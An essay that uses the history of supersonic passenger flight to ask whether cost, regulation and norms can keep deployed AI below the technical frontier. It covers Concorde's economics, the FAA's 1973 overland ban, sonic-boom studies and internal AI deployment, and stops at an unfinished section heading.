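# Whether regulation and economics can hold deployed AI below the technical frontier

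## What it means for a technology in use to stay below the frontier

Passenger aircraft fly more slowly than the technology allows. Their speed rose every decade until the late 1950s and has barely changed since. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski set out the record in a talk, Idle Words' *Web Design* (2014): the Junkers G-24 of the 1920s carried 14 passengers at 170 kilometers an hour, the DC-3 of the 1930s reached 333, and the Boeing 707 crossed the Atlantic at nearly 1,000. Chuck Yeager flew faster than sound in 1947, and by the 1950s several air forces had supersonic jets. Supersonic airliners seemed certain to follow, and two did, the Soviet Tu-144 and the British-French Concorde, but neither was a commercial success. No airline has carried passengers at supersonic speed since Concorde's last flight in 2003. The Boeing 787, one of the newest airliners in service, is slower than the 707.

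The AI in use could likewise settle well below what developers can build, because stronger versions cost too much or face regulation or public hostility. Cegłowski made an early form of this argument about computing in general. He gave three reasons why airliners stopped getting faster: each gain in speed cost more than the last, supersonic flight harmed people who were not on board, and existing aircraft were good enough. He expected the internet of 2060 to look recognizably like that of 2014. Ken Thomas, a specialist in banking regulation, has since applied the lesson of Concorde to AI in an opinion piece for *American Banker*. He pays $20 a month for ChatGPT and would not pay $200 for what he calls the "Mach-2 version".

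Set out in steps, the argument from aviation to AI has six premises.

1. Showing that a technology works does not put it into use. Somebody has to find it worth deploying.
2. Cost, law and social norms can make the more capable version not worth deploying, even when it works and some people want it.
3. In aviation these forces kept passenger speed below the frontier for decades.
4. The same forces act on AI.
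5. They will stay strong enough to matter as AI becomes more capable and cheaper to run.
6. They bind everyone who could deploy stronger AI, including the companies that develop it, people who run their own copies, and firms in other countries.

If all six premises are true, the AI that people use can stay below the technical frontier for decades. Few people would dispute the first, and the fourth is true at least in a weak sense, since AI has running costs and laws that apply to it. The argument depends mostly on the fifth and sixth, and aviation offers little evidence for either. The frontier of aircraft speed itself stopped moving. Cegłowski noted in 2014 that the SR-71, an American spy plane from the 1960s, still held the records. Also, nobody can copy a supersonic airliner the way they can copy software, or fly one unnoticed.

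### Models, deployment and release

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A developer trains the model by running thousands of chips for weeks or months to adjust these numbers until the model performs well. After that, anyone who has the parameters and enough chips can run the model as often as they like, each time at a small fraction of the training cost. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same model can also do more when each run uses more computation, in some cases far more than its training alone would suggest.

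The *technical frontier* is the most capable version of a technology that anyone has shown to work. In AI, it is often a model that a company has not yet released. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published detailed test results for a model named Mythos before releasing it, and they showed a large improvement in the skills needed for hacking.

*Deployment* means putting a technology to regular practical use, rather than building or testing it. A technology can evidently be deployed while it still fails often. OpenAI's researchers, for example, deploy AI when they hand their own work to coding agents, programs that let a model carry out a task over many steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures the extent of this use. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human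 help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at about 75% of the harder coding tasks involved in running models.

*General release* makes a model available to any customer or to the public, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. *Internal use* is a developer's use of its own unreleased model for real work. Anthropic reported that Mythos was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development" and that it made staff four times as productive on average.

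The *deployment gap* is the distance between the technical frontier and what is in use. Its size varies by user. While Anthropic's staff had Mythos and its customers did not, there was hardly any gap for the staff, but the gap for customers was the difference between Mythos and the best Claude model on sale.

Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define it as making a system available only within the organization that developed it, once the system is doing useful work there. Charnock and colleagues count any model that does sensitive work inside a developer, such as AI research or the production of training data, even if the public can buy the same model. The narrower definition fits the question of what the public lacks, but the wider one also covers the part of the gap that can remain after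 release, because a released model may still be able to do more inside the developer. Kwon and Casper note that developers often run "helpful-only" versions, trained to comply with any request, and may give them access to private code or the power to start training runs.

### A fixed limit and a moving lag

Deployed technology can stay below the frontier in two ways, with very different results. A *fixed limit* is a ceiling that stays in place while the frontier advances, like the speed of sound for airliners. A *moving lag* is a delay between the first demonstration of each new capability and its deployment. Suppose the frontier score on some measure of AI capability is 100 today and doubles every year.

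| Year | Frontier | In use, with a one-year lag | In use, with a fixed limit of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 800 | 400 | 200 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 1,600 | 200 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 51,200 | 200 |

With the lag, users always have half of what is possible, and the gap in points widens every year, but their own level has no ceiling. By year 3 they have passed the fixed limit, and by year 10 they are at 256 times that limit. The doubling is only for illustration. If F(t) is the frontier at time t and d is a constant delay, the capability in use is F(t − d), which grows without bound whenever F does.

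A lag produces a ceiling only if it grows by a full year every year. Airliners' lag has grown this way, and in 2026 they are 79 years behind Yeager's supersonic flight. If a lag grew by only half a year each year, users would still advance along the frontier's earlier path, at half the speed.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote on November 30, 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. These are gaps between rival developers, not between the frontier and the public, but they suggest how long one company could keep a capability off the market by withholding it, if the next company to reach it chose to sell.

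In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reported the decision. Such a delay is a moving lag, and it slows a company's own frontier rather than widening the gap between that frontier and the technology in use. In the doubling example, a six-week delay would leave capability about 8% lower on any given date.

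It also matters which measure of a technology is limited. Around 2005 Intel gave up on a 7-gigahertz processor because it produced too much heat, and began to put several slower cores on each chip. Cegłowski took this as a sign that computing was leveling off. Clock speed did level off, but this did little to limit what computers could do, and chips with thousands of cores working in parallel went on to train today's AI models. Speed is nearly all of the capability in question for an airliner, whereas AI has no single measure like that.

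### The condition for deployment

Someone with access to a technology has reason to deploy it when

V > C + R + pL

Here V is the value the deployer can capture, C is the deployer's own cost, and R is the cost of complying with rules, including the cost of waiting for approval. The last term, pL, is the chance of a penalty or liability multiplied by its size. Where a less capable version is already in use, each term stands for the difference between the two versions, so V is small if the existing version is good enough. For Concorde, V was the value of crossing the Atlantic in about three hours instead of six or seven, which most travelers put below the extra fare.

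V includes only what the deployer captures. The condition leaves out the harm that a sonic boom does to people on the ground until a legislature, a court or an angry public forces the deployer to account for it.

Take a company that could earn 100 from a new system. The system costs 60 to build and run, compliance costs 20, and there is a 5% chance of a penalty of 300, which adds 15. The total is 95, so the company goes ahead. Each of the three forces can reverse that decision through a different term:

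- Cost acts on C. If chips become dearer and C rises to 70, the total is 105.
- Law acts mainly on R. A new testing requirement that raises R to 30 has the same effect. A ban goes further, since it leaves no lawful way to comply at any price, as with the American rule of 1973 against civil supersonic flight over land.
- Norms act mainly on pL, where the penalty may be lost customers, staff or reputation. If public hostility doubles the chance of the penalty to 10%, the total is 110.

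The division is imperfect, because laws also impose fines, and a norm can lower V when customers refuse to buy. Norms can be more durable than they seem. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes norms about acceptable speech that people enforce partly because they fear being punished if they don't. Such a norm could persist even if very few people agreed with the reasons for it.

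The condition also shows why the fifth premise is hard to satisfy. A more capable model is usually worth more to whoever deploys it, and a given level of capability tends to become cheaper to run. If V in the example doubles to 200, none of the three obstacles still stops the company. As the frontier advances, a limit stays fixed only if R or pL grows with V, or if the extra capability turns out to be worth little to anyone, as extra speed was to most air travelers.

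The sixth premise is difficult because it requires the condition to fail for every actor able to deploy the technology. Internal use will probably meet the condition first. A developer that automates its own research gains a great deal, and it can accept weaker safeguards because the users are its employees. It is also less likely to be penalized. Kwon and Casper point out that internal systems produce none of the user reports, press coverage or outside research that follow a public release, so regulators cannot establish on their own which systems exist or what they can do.

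### What counts as a limit that held

A limit on deployment has held if somebody demonstrated the capability, somebody able to use it wanted to, and it still went unused for decades. The second requirement rules out technologies nobody wants. Grace observes that people eat almost no sand, which takes no restraint because nobody wants to eat it. The third rules out shorter delays. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace uses the case to argue that economic forces are weaker than people assume. It is good evidence for that, but eleven years is too short to count as a limit that held.

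Other definitions are narrower. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which an actor might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms to others. That excludes technologies abandoned because of their price. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas uses "restraint" only for a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely and treats delay as something less. A definition suited to whether deployed AI can stay below the frontier must also count limits set by cost, although a limit that rests on cost alone weakens whenever prices fall.

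Supersonic passenger flight meets the test, with a qualification. Supersonic flight was clearly possible by 1947, and airlines wanted it. Pan Am reserved six Concordes in 1963, and at one point airlines held options on more than 100. The limit then held completely over the United States. Over the oceans, 14 Concordes were an exception for 27 years, while nearly everyone else crossed below the speed of sound. An exception that small is compatible with a limit on what people in general use, but it would matter more for a technology where 14 users could affect everyone else.

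No limit on present-day AI can meet the third requirement yet, because ChatGPT was released only in November 2022. A restriction that has lasted two years could be a fixed limit or the early part of a lag, and we can't tell which from its record so far. Better evidence is whether its rules and penalties would tighten as stronger AI becomes more valuable and cheaper, and whether they reach everyone who has the model.

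## How cost kept passenger flight subsonic

Supersonic airliners cost more to fly than subsonic ones for physical reasons, and decades of engineering have reduced the difference without removing it. In the condition for deployment, C stayed high while V, the amount travelers would pay to save a few hours, stayed modest. The American ban on supersonic flight over land also mattered, but it did not apply over the oceans, so ocean routes give some idea of how cost limited supersonic flight without the ban.

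### Why faster flight uses more fuel

In level flight, an aircraft's engines must produce enough thrust to match drag, the resistance of the air. Near Mach 1, the speed of sound, the air ahead can't move aside in time and forms shock waves, which add to the drag, so the engines burn more fuel. According to The New Daily (2025), the cost of that extra fuel is why airliners have cruised at around 85% of the speed of sound for decades.

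Engineers measure aerodynamic efficiency by the ratio of lift to drag. Lift equals weight in level flight, so

thrust needed = weight ÷ lift-to-drag ratio

*Supersonic Cruise Technology* (McLean, 1985), a NASA history, gives lift-to-drag ratios of 7.0 to 7.5 for the supersonic designs of the early 1960s. A subsonic airliner reaches about 17. At a weight of 150 tonnes, the supersonic aircraft therefore needs at least 20 tonnes of thrust and the subsonic one about 9. Arriving sooner does not offset the higher drag, because the energy needed to fly a given distance is the drag multiplied by that distance.

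A supersonic airliner also has to take off, climb and land at subsonic speeds, which require different engines and wings. The best subsonic engine is a turbofan with a large fan, which pushes a lot of air backward fairly slowly. At Mach 2, twice the speed of sound, a turbojet does better because it expels less air much faster. McLean explains that a turbofan can match a turbojet's thrust only if it is wider or burns extra fuel behind the fan. Thin, swept-back wings suit supersonic flight but give too little lift at landing speed. Concorde therefore approached the runway with its nose high, which created vortices over the wings that added lift.

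Speed also raises construction costs. *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere*, a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, puts the limit for an aluminum airframe at about Mach 2.2. Faster aircraft need titanium or composites.

All that fuel leaves little capacity for passengers. Concorde could give only about 6% of its weight to passengers and cargo, compared with 20% for a Boeing 747 and 24% for modern jetliners. If an aircraft's structure grows by 1% of total weight and the payload has to shrink to compensate, a 747 loses a twentieth of its payload and Concorde loses a sixth. Concorde's designers planned for 128 passengers and ended up with 90 to 100 on Atlantic flights. With 2% less range, it could not have crossed the Atlantic. Newer designs have the same problem. *Environmental limits on supersonic aircraft in 2035* (Rutherford, Eastham and colleagues, 2022) describes one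 based on a current project. It would weigh 191 tonnes, about as much as a Boeing 767, but seat 75 people, less than a third as many.

A common estimate is that supersonic travel takes 5 to 7 times as much fuel as subsonic travel. *Environmental performance of emerging supersonic transport aircraft* (Kharina, MacDonald and Rutherford, 2018) found the same range per passenger for a proposed 55-seat aircraft compared with the newest subsonic models. Its estimates ran from 3 times, for the best engine against subsonic business class, to 9 times, for the worst engine against economy. The gap between Concorde and the 747 of its day was smaller. Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs* puts it at 3.5 times the fuel per passenger-mile, and Pan Am estimated two to three times.

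### The cost of a seat on Concorde

Concorde cost about twice as much as a 747 to buy and to operate but carried about a quarter as many passengers, so each seat was about eight times as expensive. But Concorde crossed the Atlantic in half the time, so each seat could in principle make twice as many crossings.

"Twice as much" could refer to the operating cost per trip or per hour. An hourly figure would need adjusting for speed, because the faster aircraft covers more distance in an hour, but a per-trip figure already reflects the time saved. The only hourly figures at hand support the hourly reading. Travel Radar, an aviation news site, gives $3,800 per hour for Concorde in 1972 and $1,835 for a Boeing 707, a ratio of about two. However, the 707 was much smaller than the 747, and the Concorde figure must have been a forecast because the aircraft did not enter service until 1976.

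*Variables Affecting a Supersonic Transport Market*, a 1980 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, measured an aircraft's output in seat-miles, the number of seats multiplied by the miles flown. At cruising speed, a 747 with 405 seats produced 232,875 seat-miles an hour. Concorde flew more than twice as fast but had only 90 seats, so it produced 117,000. Because this was about half the 747's output, "twice as much per hour" for Concorde becomes about four times as much per seat-mile.

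The purchase price also has to be adjusted for hours flown, because an aircraft on the ground burns no fuel but still has to be paid for. British Airways' Concordes flew an average of 2.6 hours a day instead of the expected 7.5. The last row of the table assumes that a 747 flew 7.5 hours a day.

| Cost | Basis of comparison | Concorde's cost per seat-mile (747 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | Twice as much per trip | 9 |
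| Operating | Twice as much per hour | 4 |
| Purchase | Same flying hours per day | 4 |
| Purchase | 2.6 hours a day against 7.5 | 11.5 |

An operating-cost ratio of four is more plausible than one of nine. Fuel is the only large expense that flying faster does not spread over more miles, and Concorde used only about three and a half times as much fuel per passenger-mile as the 747. Four may be somewhat high, since a 747 presumably cost more per hour than a 707.

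Much of Concorde's disadvantage came from changes in its competition and its costs while it was under development. When Britain and France agreed to build it in 1962, the 707 was the aircraft to beat. On the 1972 figures, Concorde would have cost about 3.2 cents per seat-mile, only 13% more than the 707 at about 2.9. But the 747 entered service in 1970 with more than three times as many seats, and the 1973 oil crisis raised the price of fuel, which Concorde used heavily.

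Empty seats raised the cost per passenger further. Kharina and colleagues cite reports that British Airways filled 50 to 60% of its Concorde seats between London and New York in 2002. With 55% of seats filled, each passenger had to cover the cost of 1.8 seats. There was a limit to how much British Airways could raise fares to cover this. In 1983 a return Concorde ticket cost £2,399, about a fifth more than subsonic first class.

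### Concorde's years in service

The British and French governments paid for Concorde, largely for prestige and industrial policy. Their 1962 treaty had no exit clause. When Britain tried to withdraw in 1964, France refused, and British ministers expected that if Britain left anyway, it would lose in court and owe half the cost without getting an aircraft. McLean puts the total cost at about $4 billion by 1977, ten times the 1965 estimate.

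Pan Am flew mostly over oceans and had been the first airline to reserve Concordes, but it turned the aircraft down in early 1973, before that year's oil crisis. Time reported that Pan Am's executives doubted the aircraft would be profitable. Nearly every other airline also withdrew. Only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned, put Concorde into service, with 14 aircraft between them. A British minister told Parliament that they paid about £7 million less per aircraft than it cost to produce (Hansard, 1975).

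In their first five years of flying Concorde, both airlines lost money on it almost every year, even before depreciation. Only the London to New York route made a profit. Hansard (1982) records an operating deficit of £2.047 million on British Airways' Concorde services in 1980–81. A question to the government in the same source put development costs at £1,126 million. British Airways was subsidised through the aircraft themselves and paid no interest on their development costs. It received no operating subsidy, according to another minister in Hansard (1980).

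British Airways eventually made Concorde profitable by dropping its other scheduled routes, raising fares and cutting overhead, but that profit excluded the cost of developing and buying the aircraft. In 1979, ministers gave two forecasts of Concorde's surplus over five years, £15 million and £70 million. According to Hansard, to cover the cost of its aircraft and spare parts under its normal accounting rules, the airline would have needed another £65 million under the lower forecast and another £10 million under the higher one.

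After an Air France Concorde crashed near Paris in July 2000, the Air France and British Airways fleets were grounded for more than a year. AIN (2003), an aviation magazine, observed that customers had learned to do business without Concorde and many did not come back. Air France wanted to stop flying the aircraft, which would have nearly doubled British Airways' maintenance and spare parts costs. Both airlines retired Concorde in 2003.

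### The Tu-144 and the Boeing 2707

The Soviet Union withdrew its supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, in 1978, even though the state owned the airline and did not expect a commercial return. The aircraft had first flown in December 1968, ahead of Concorde, but Kharina and colleagues count only 102 commercial flights before its withdrawal. It had to use its afterburners, which inject fuel into the engine exhaust for extra thrust, throughout supersonic flight, whereas Concorde could cruise without them. This limited the Tu-144's range to about 1,600 miles at first. The cabin was so loud that passengers passed notes to communicate. The state could ignore ticket revenue, but it had other uses for the fuel, and an operations director at Aeroflot, the state airline, later said that the aircraft had become too expensive to run.

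The United States set out to build an airliner larger and faster than Concorde. President Kennedy announced the program in June 1963, the day after Pan Am's reservation of Concordes became public. The government compared proposals in four rounds over nearly three years, and McLean reports that no combination of airframe and engine met all the criteria. The government still chose Boeing's 2707 at the end of 1966. Its wings were designed to swing outward for landing and back for cruising, but the aircraft became so heavy that it could not cross the Atlantic, and each correction added more weight. Boeing gave up the swinging wings in 1968 and started again with a fixed-wing design for 250 to 300 passengers.

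In late 1969 the Department of Transportation lowered the limit on engine noise by 12 decibels. To meet it, Boeing's supersonic 2707 needed heavier engines and a heavier wing. It would now weigh 100,000 pounds more than a 747, carry two-thirds as many passengers and cost twice as much to buy. Boeing told the department that it no longer planned to produce the aircraft and that the government would have to pay for any further changes. Congress cut off funding in 1971 after a large environmental campaign, but by then Boeing had given up on selling the airliner. Boeing had also paid for all of the 747's development, while it objected to paying even a quarter of the cost of the 2707.

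Cost and law are difficult to separate here because the noise limit added weight, and therefore cost, to Boeing's 2707. The 2707 might also have had a much smaller cost disadvantage than Concorde. The Office of Technology Assessment reported an estimate that an aircraft of its type would cost 3.6 to 4 times as much to build as a subsonic equivalent, but only 1.35 to 1.45 times as much to operate overall, because it would carry twice as many passengers a day as a subsonic aircraft of the same size. The office warned that opinion on these figures was still divided. Boeing's refusal to risk its own money is probably better evidence of the aircraft's economics than the estimate.

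### Ocean routes as a natural experiment

The American ban of 1973 and similar rules in other countries left supersonic flight over the oceans legal. If these rules had been the main obstacle, supersonic service should have spread on ocean routes, starting with the North Atlantic, which had many rich travelers and was long enough to benefit from the extra speed. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a supersonic airliner has twice the output of a subsonic one only on flights longer than about 2,000 nautical miles, because time lost at airports is a larger share of shorter trips.

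In 27 years, supersonic service on these routes never grew beyond two airlines and 14 aircraft. Even London to New York, the only profitable route, had empty seats in its last years. In the 1990s NASA and several manufacturers tried again with a 300-seat design, which they expected to be profitable on ocean routes alone. That program ended in 1999, when the design could not match the running costs of subsonic aircraft or meet the stricter airport noise rules likely to apply by the time it flew.

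Concorde is an imperfect test of the effect of cost, because landing restrictions and limited range also held it back. New York's airports kept it out until a Supreme Court decision in 1977, and McLean blames limited landing rights for the few hours it flew. Those restrictions can explain a slow start, but not why no other airline bought a supersonic aircraft in the quarter century after 1977. The two governments closed the production lines in 1979 because they could not find buyers. Concorde's range was a more lasting handicap. It could not cross the Pacific without refueling, so the Atlantic was the only large ocean market it really tested.

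A more serious objection is that the land ban also raised costs over the ocean. Airlines buy fewer aircraft if they can't fly them between New York and Los Angeles, so each one has to cover more of the development cost. Boom Supersonic's *Why hasn't airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* makes a version of this argument, though the company is developing a supersonic airliner and so has an interest in the answer. Boom blames the ban for "busting the business case" after 1973, but concedes that Concorde had "unworkable airline economics" and that the 2707 would have been worse.

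The ban did make the market smaller. Rutherford and colleagues estimated how many supersonic aircraft airlines could operate profitably in 2035, based on what passengers would pay to save time. Without a ban, they found a market for 230 to 240 aircraft with 75 seats. Under a ban, the market disappeared in their central case and fell by 95% even under their most favorable economic assumptions. An earlier study with much the same model found a market for 440 to 470 aircraft with 65 seats, and 80 to 95% fewer under a ban. NASA (2023) also found that overland routes would lower ticket prices and make the market more than five times as large.

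A larger market might not have made Concorde profitable. Development cost £1,126 million, or about £70 million for each of the 16 production aircraft. Over 200 aircraft, roughly the number the British manufacturer had once hoped to sell, it would have been under £6 million each. But the airlines never paid for development, and they bought the aircraft for less than the cost of building them. The governments had therefore already covered most of the extra cost of a short production run, and Concorde still lost money on every route except one. A larger fleet would have saved on maintenance and spare parts but done little to reduce fuel costs. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that, for a later and larger supersonic airliner, enough extra sales to cut the purchase price by 30% would lower fares by only about 7%.

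The objection is stronger over a longer period. Subsonic airliners became cheaper through decades of sales and redesign that supersonic airliners never had. The Office of Technology Assessment reported an estimate by aerospace industry officials that reasonably vigorous technical progress could reduce the difference in total operating cost to perhaps 20 to 30% by about 1990. The office expected supersonic aircraft to keep using substantially more fuel, so a rise in fuel prices could undo some of the gain. The record on ocean routes cannot show how much forty years of overland sales would have reduced costs. The ban may also have been decisive for private jets. Boom Supersonic says they fly 75% of their miles over land, and the National Research Council's *Commercial Supersonic Technology* (2001) called the sonic boom the major barrier to supersonic business jets but "a major, but not the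 only, barrier" to supersonic airliners.

The ban therefore mattered more to whether supersonic airliners exist than to how most people travel. Without a ban, the 240 aircraft that Rutherford and colleagues project would be 17 times Concorde's fleet, but they would provide only 0.6% of the world's airline capacity, measured in seat-kilometers. Their passengers would have to value their time at about $300 an hour, or about $1,350 for the 4.5 hours saved on an average round trip. A study cited by the Office of Technology Assessment found that business travelers would pay about 2.6 times their hourly income to save an hour of flight, and other travelers 1.3 times. At those rates, a business traveler would need to earn about $115 an hour to choose the faster aircraft, and a tourist about $230. Cost alone would keep more than 99% of air travel subsonic, and a ban on overland flight would eliminate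 most or all of the remaining supersonic travel.

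## How a ban on overland supersonic flight lasted, and why it is being replaced

Supersonic flight cost too much for nearly all passengers, and the law prevented the rest from flying supersonic over land. In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound anywhere in the country. The ban was still in force 53 years later, in August 2026, when the comment period closed on an FAA proposal to replace it.

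### Sonic boom tests over two cities

The shock waves from a supersonic aircraft merge into two before they reach the ground, one from the nose and one from the tail, and people below hear a crack like thunder. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that this boom continues for as long as the aircraft stays above Mach 1, so it reaches people all along the route. Engineers measure a boom by its overpressure, the sudden rise in air pressure as it passes, in pounds per square foot (psf). Normal air pressure at sea level is about 2,100 psf.

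The first study of how a city reacts to sonic booms took place in St. Louis. Nixon and Borsky (1966) report in *Effects of Sonic Boom on People* that Air Force B-58 bombers produced about 150 booms there between July 1961 and April 1962, some as strong as 3 pounds per square foot. Interviewers spoke to about 1,000 residents twice, telling them only that the survey was about life in their community. About 90% said the booms had interfered with their daily lives, mostly by shaking the house or startling them. About 35% were annoyed, and fewer than 1% had filed a formal complaint.

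Besides the strength of the boom, people's reactions depended on the time of day, whether they thought the flights were necessary, and whether they believed their homes had been damaged. Nixon and Borsky concluded that no single overpressure could define what a community would accept.

In 1964 the government tested sonic booms over a second city, this time imitating an airline schedule. Military jets flew over Oklahoma City eight times a day from February to July and produced 1,253 booms. *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* (Borsky, 1965) reports the results of three rounds of interviews with almost 3,000 adults.

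| Period in 1964 | Average boom under the flight path | Seriously annoyed | Could live with eight booms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 3 to April 19 | 1.13 psf | 37% | Over 90% |
| April 20 to June 14 | 1.23 psf | 44% | 81% |
| June 15 to July 25 | 1.60 psf | 56% | 73% |

The booms became stronger in each period, so these figures don't show how much of the change came from stronger booms and how much from longer exposure. Borsky thought strength explained most of it. He also emphasized that an overwhelming majority could live with the booms, but the quarter who could not would have been a very large number of people nationally. The study covered residents up to 16 miles from the flight path. A strip extending that far on either side of a route from New York to Los Angeles would cover about 79,000 square miles, slightly more than Nebraska, and every supersonic flight along the route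 would send a boom across it.

Oklahoma City was probably more tolerant than most places. Jalopnik's *Why The Air Force Bombarded Oklahoma City With Sonic Booms* accuses the FAA of choosing it for that reason, since the FAA and the Air Force were the area's largest employers. Borsky found that residents with ties to aviation reacted much like everyone else, but he thought the industry's importance to the city had made people in general more favorable. Among residents with the least favorable attitudes, only 57% said at the end that they could live with the booms. The tests also included no night flights.

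Few residents complained to the FAA during the tests, but that is a poor measure of how they felt, because about 70% did not know where to complain and only 4% thought there was a very good chance that complaining would help. More than 40% believed that the booms had damaged their homes, although engineers found no significant damage to the test houses they had fitted with instruments. According to Jalopnik, 9,594 people complained of damage to buildings, and the government paid 229 of them a total of $12,845. Some residents went to court, and We Are The Mighty's *That time the Air Force bombarded Oklahoma City with sonic booms* reports that a restraining order briefly stopped the flights in May, until another ruling overturned it.

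### Why the FAA limited speed

The FAA attributes the ban to the public backlash against its tests. Congress gave the agency authority over sonic booms in 1968, and the agency proposed a ban in April 1970. During the comment period, some opponents of supersonic flight asked the FAA to forbid even test flights, while others asked it to include military aircraft, over which it had no such authority. The final rule, published in the Federal Register in March 1973, met some of their demands. It extended the ban to coastal waters, dropped an exemption for flights "necessary for aircraft development", and required companies to show why they could not test over the ocean.

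The FAA has since described its intent as "not to prohibit supersonic speed per se, but to protect the public" from booms. Yet the rule set a limit of Mach 1 however quiet the aircraft was, because the FAA could neither choose an acceptable boom nor check whether a flight had exceeded it. Companies had asked for permission to make "acceptable" booms, but according to the FAA none of them offered evidence for any particular level, or even that overpressure was the right measure of annoyance. The strength of a boom on the ground also varied with the weather, and pilots had no way of knowing it. But they did have a machmeter, which shows speed as a multiple of the speed of sound and gave a "clear and unambiguous indicator of violation".

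The ban is a *proxy rule*, which limits something easy to measure instead of the harm itself. Such a rule is easy to enforce. The FAA did not have to place microphones along every route or decide how much annoyance the public should tolerate. Laws that apply to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation have the same advantage.

A proxy rule is justified only as long as the thing it limits causes the harm. In 1973, banning supersonic flight had nearly the same effect as banning sonic booms. But if an aircraft can exceed Mach 1 without a boom reaching the ground, the speed limit forbids a flight that does none of the harm it was meant to prevent. The FAA foresaw this, and its rule allowed test flights for research into quieter aircraft. It even allowed flights outside the test areas if the operator could show that no measurable boom would reach the surface under any foreseeable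 conditions.

### How the ban sustained itself

One commenter warned the FAA that the ban would make it unrealistic to seek financing for small supersonic aircraft. A company would have to pay for the design, a prototype and testing before it could learn whether anyone would be allowed to fly the aircraft. The FAA did not deny this, but replied that companies should weigh the risk against the potential market and that the public should not have to bear it for them. It also acted years before airlines were likely to fly supersonic aircraft over the country, so that companies would not invest in the belief that it might eventually permit regular sonic booms over land.

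The ban then helped to preserve the conditions that had justified it. Without an overland market, companies had less reason to pay for quieter supersonic designs. Researchers needed quieter aircraft to fly over people and establish what kind of boom the public would accept. Lacking them, the FAA had no standard to replace the speed limit. Airlines had little reason to lobby for repeal because they had no supersonic aircraft standing idle. An aircraft with half of Concorde's boom would have been just as illegal over land, so partial progress would not have opened the overland market.

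The FAA's statements and records fit this account. *Civil Supersonic Airplane Noise Type Certification Standards and Operating Rules*, a later FAA policy statement, acknowledged promising research on quieter booms but said the agency needed thorough research before it could consider changing the ban. By mid-2026 the FAA had issued only four special authorizations to exceed Mach 1. The first went to the rocket-powered SpaceShipOne in 2003, thirty years after the rule, and the second to a Gulfstream business jet in 2010. Boom Supersonic received one in 2024 for the XB-1, a small test aircraft, and Hermeus received one in 2026 for an uncrewed aircraft.

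High costs would have discouraged many companies anyway, so the small number of authorizations does not prove that the ban was the cause. Some investment also continued under the ban. NASA kept studying sonic booms with public money, and Boom Supersonic built the XB-1. These two efforts eventually produced the evidence against the speed limit.

### Noise limits at airports

Supersonic aircraft are also noisy at takeoff and landing, and the FAA regulated this separately. In 1978 it required them to meet the Stage 2 airport noise limit, with an exception for Concordes flown before 1980. It also said it would not certify any future supersonic aircraft that failed to meet the noise limits for new subsonic aircraft at the time of certification. The 1978 rule also extended the overland ban. Booms from Concordes approaching the United States were reaching the coast from outside its waters, so the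 FAA prohibited flights to and from American airports from causing booms on American soil, wherever the aircraft was.

The limits for subsonic aircraft then became stricter. New designs had to meet Stage 3 in 1978 and Stage 4 by 2008, and they now have to meet Stage 5. A manufacturer of supersonic aircraft therefore had to choose engines years before it knew how quiet they would need to be. Manufacturers of subsonic aircraft could meet tighter limits with larger fans, which are poorly suited to supersonic flight.

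The FAA tried several times to write a separate standard for supersonic aircraft. It asked for information in 1986, proposed limits in 1990, and withdrew the proposal in 1994 because it wanted more research. It made another proposal in 2020, then turned to negotiating an international standard instead. The cost of complying with rules, R in the condition for deployment, rose each time subsonic aircraft became quieter, without any new decision about supersonic flight, while the overland speed limit stayed at Mach 1 throughout.

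### Supersonic flight without a boom on the ground

With a technique called Mach cutoff, an aircraft can fly supersonically without its boom reaching the ground. Sound travels faster in warm air, and air is usually warmer near the ground than at cruising altitude. As a shock wave descends, its lower part moves faster than its upper part, so the wave bends upward. If the aircraft is slower than the speed of sound at ground level, the wave turns back up before it reaches the surface.

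An aircraft can keep its sonic boom from reaching the ground only at modest supersonic speeds. In a standard atmosphere, sound travels at about 660 miles an hour at 36,000 feet and 760 at sea level, so an aircraft at 36,000 feet could fly at up to 760 miles an hour, or about Mach 1.15, without a boom on the ground. The limit depends on wind and temperature, so it changes along the route and from day to day.

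NASA published measurements of Mach cutoff flights in 2016. Boom Supersonic demonstrated Mach cutoff with the XB-1 on February 10, 2025, under its special authorization. BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) describes the XB-1 as the first independently developed jet to break the sound barrier. Boom is now developing an autopilot mode that would keep an aircraft at the right speed and altitude for Mach cutoff.

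NASA has also built the X-59, an aircraft whose shape is meant to keep its shock waves from merging into a loud boom. It first flew faster than sound in June 2026. The magazine Aerospace America compares the noise expected on the ground to a car door shutting about 20 feet away. NASA plans to use the aircraft to study how communities react to quieter booms, as the government did with louder ones in St. Louis and Oklahoma City. Shaping could eventually allow faster flight over land than Mach cutoff does, but only if the public accepts some noise, and the research into how much people will accept is unfinished.

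### The proposal to replace the speed limit

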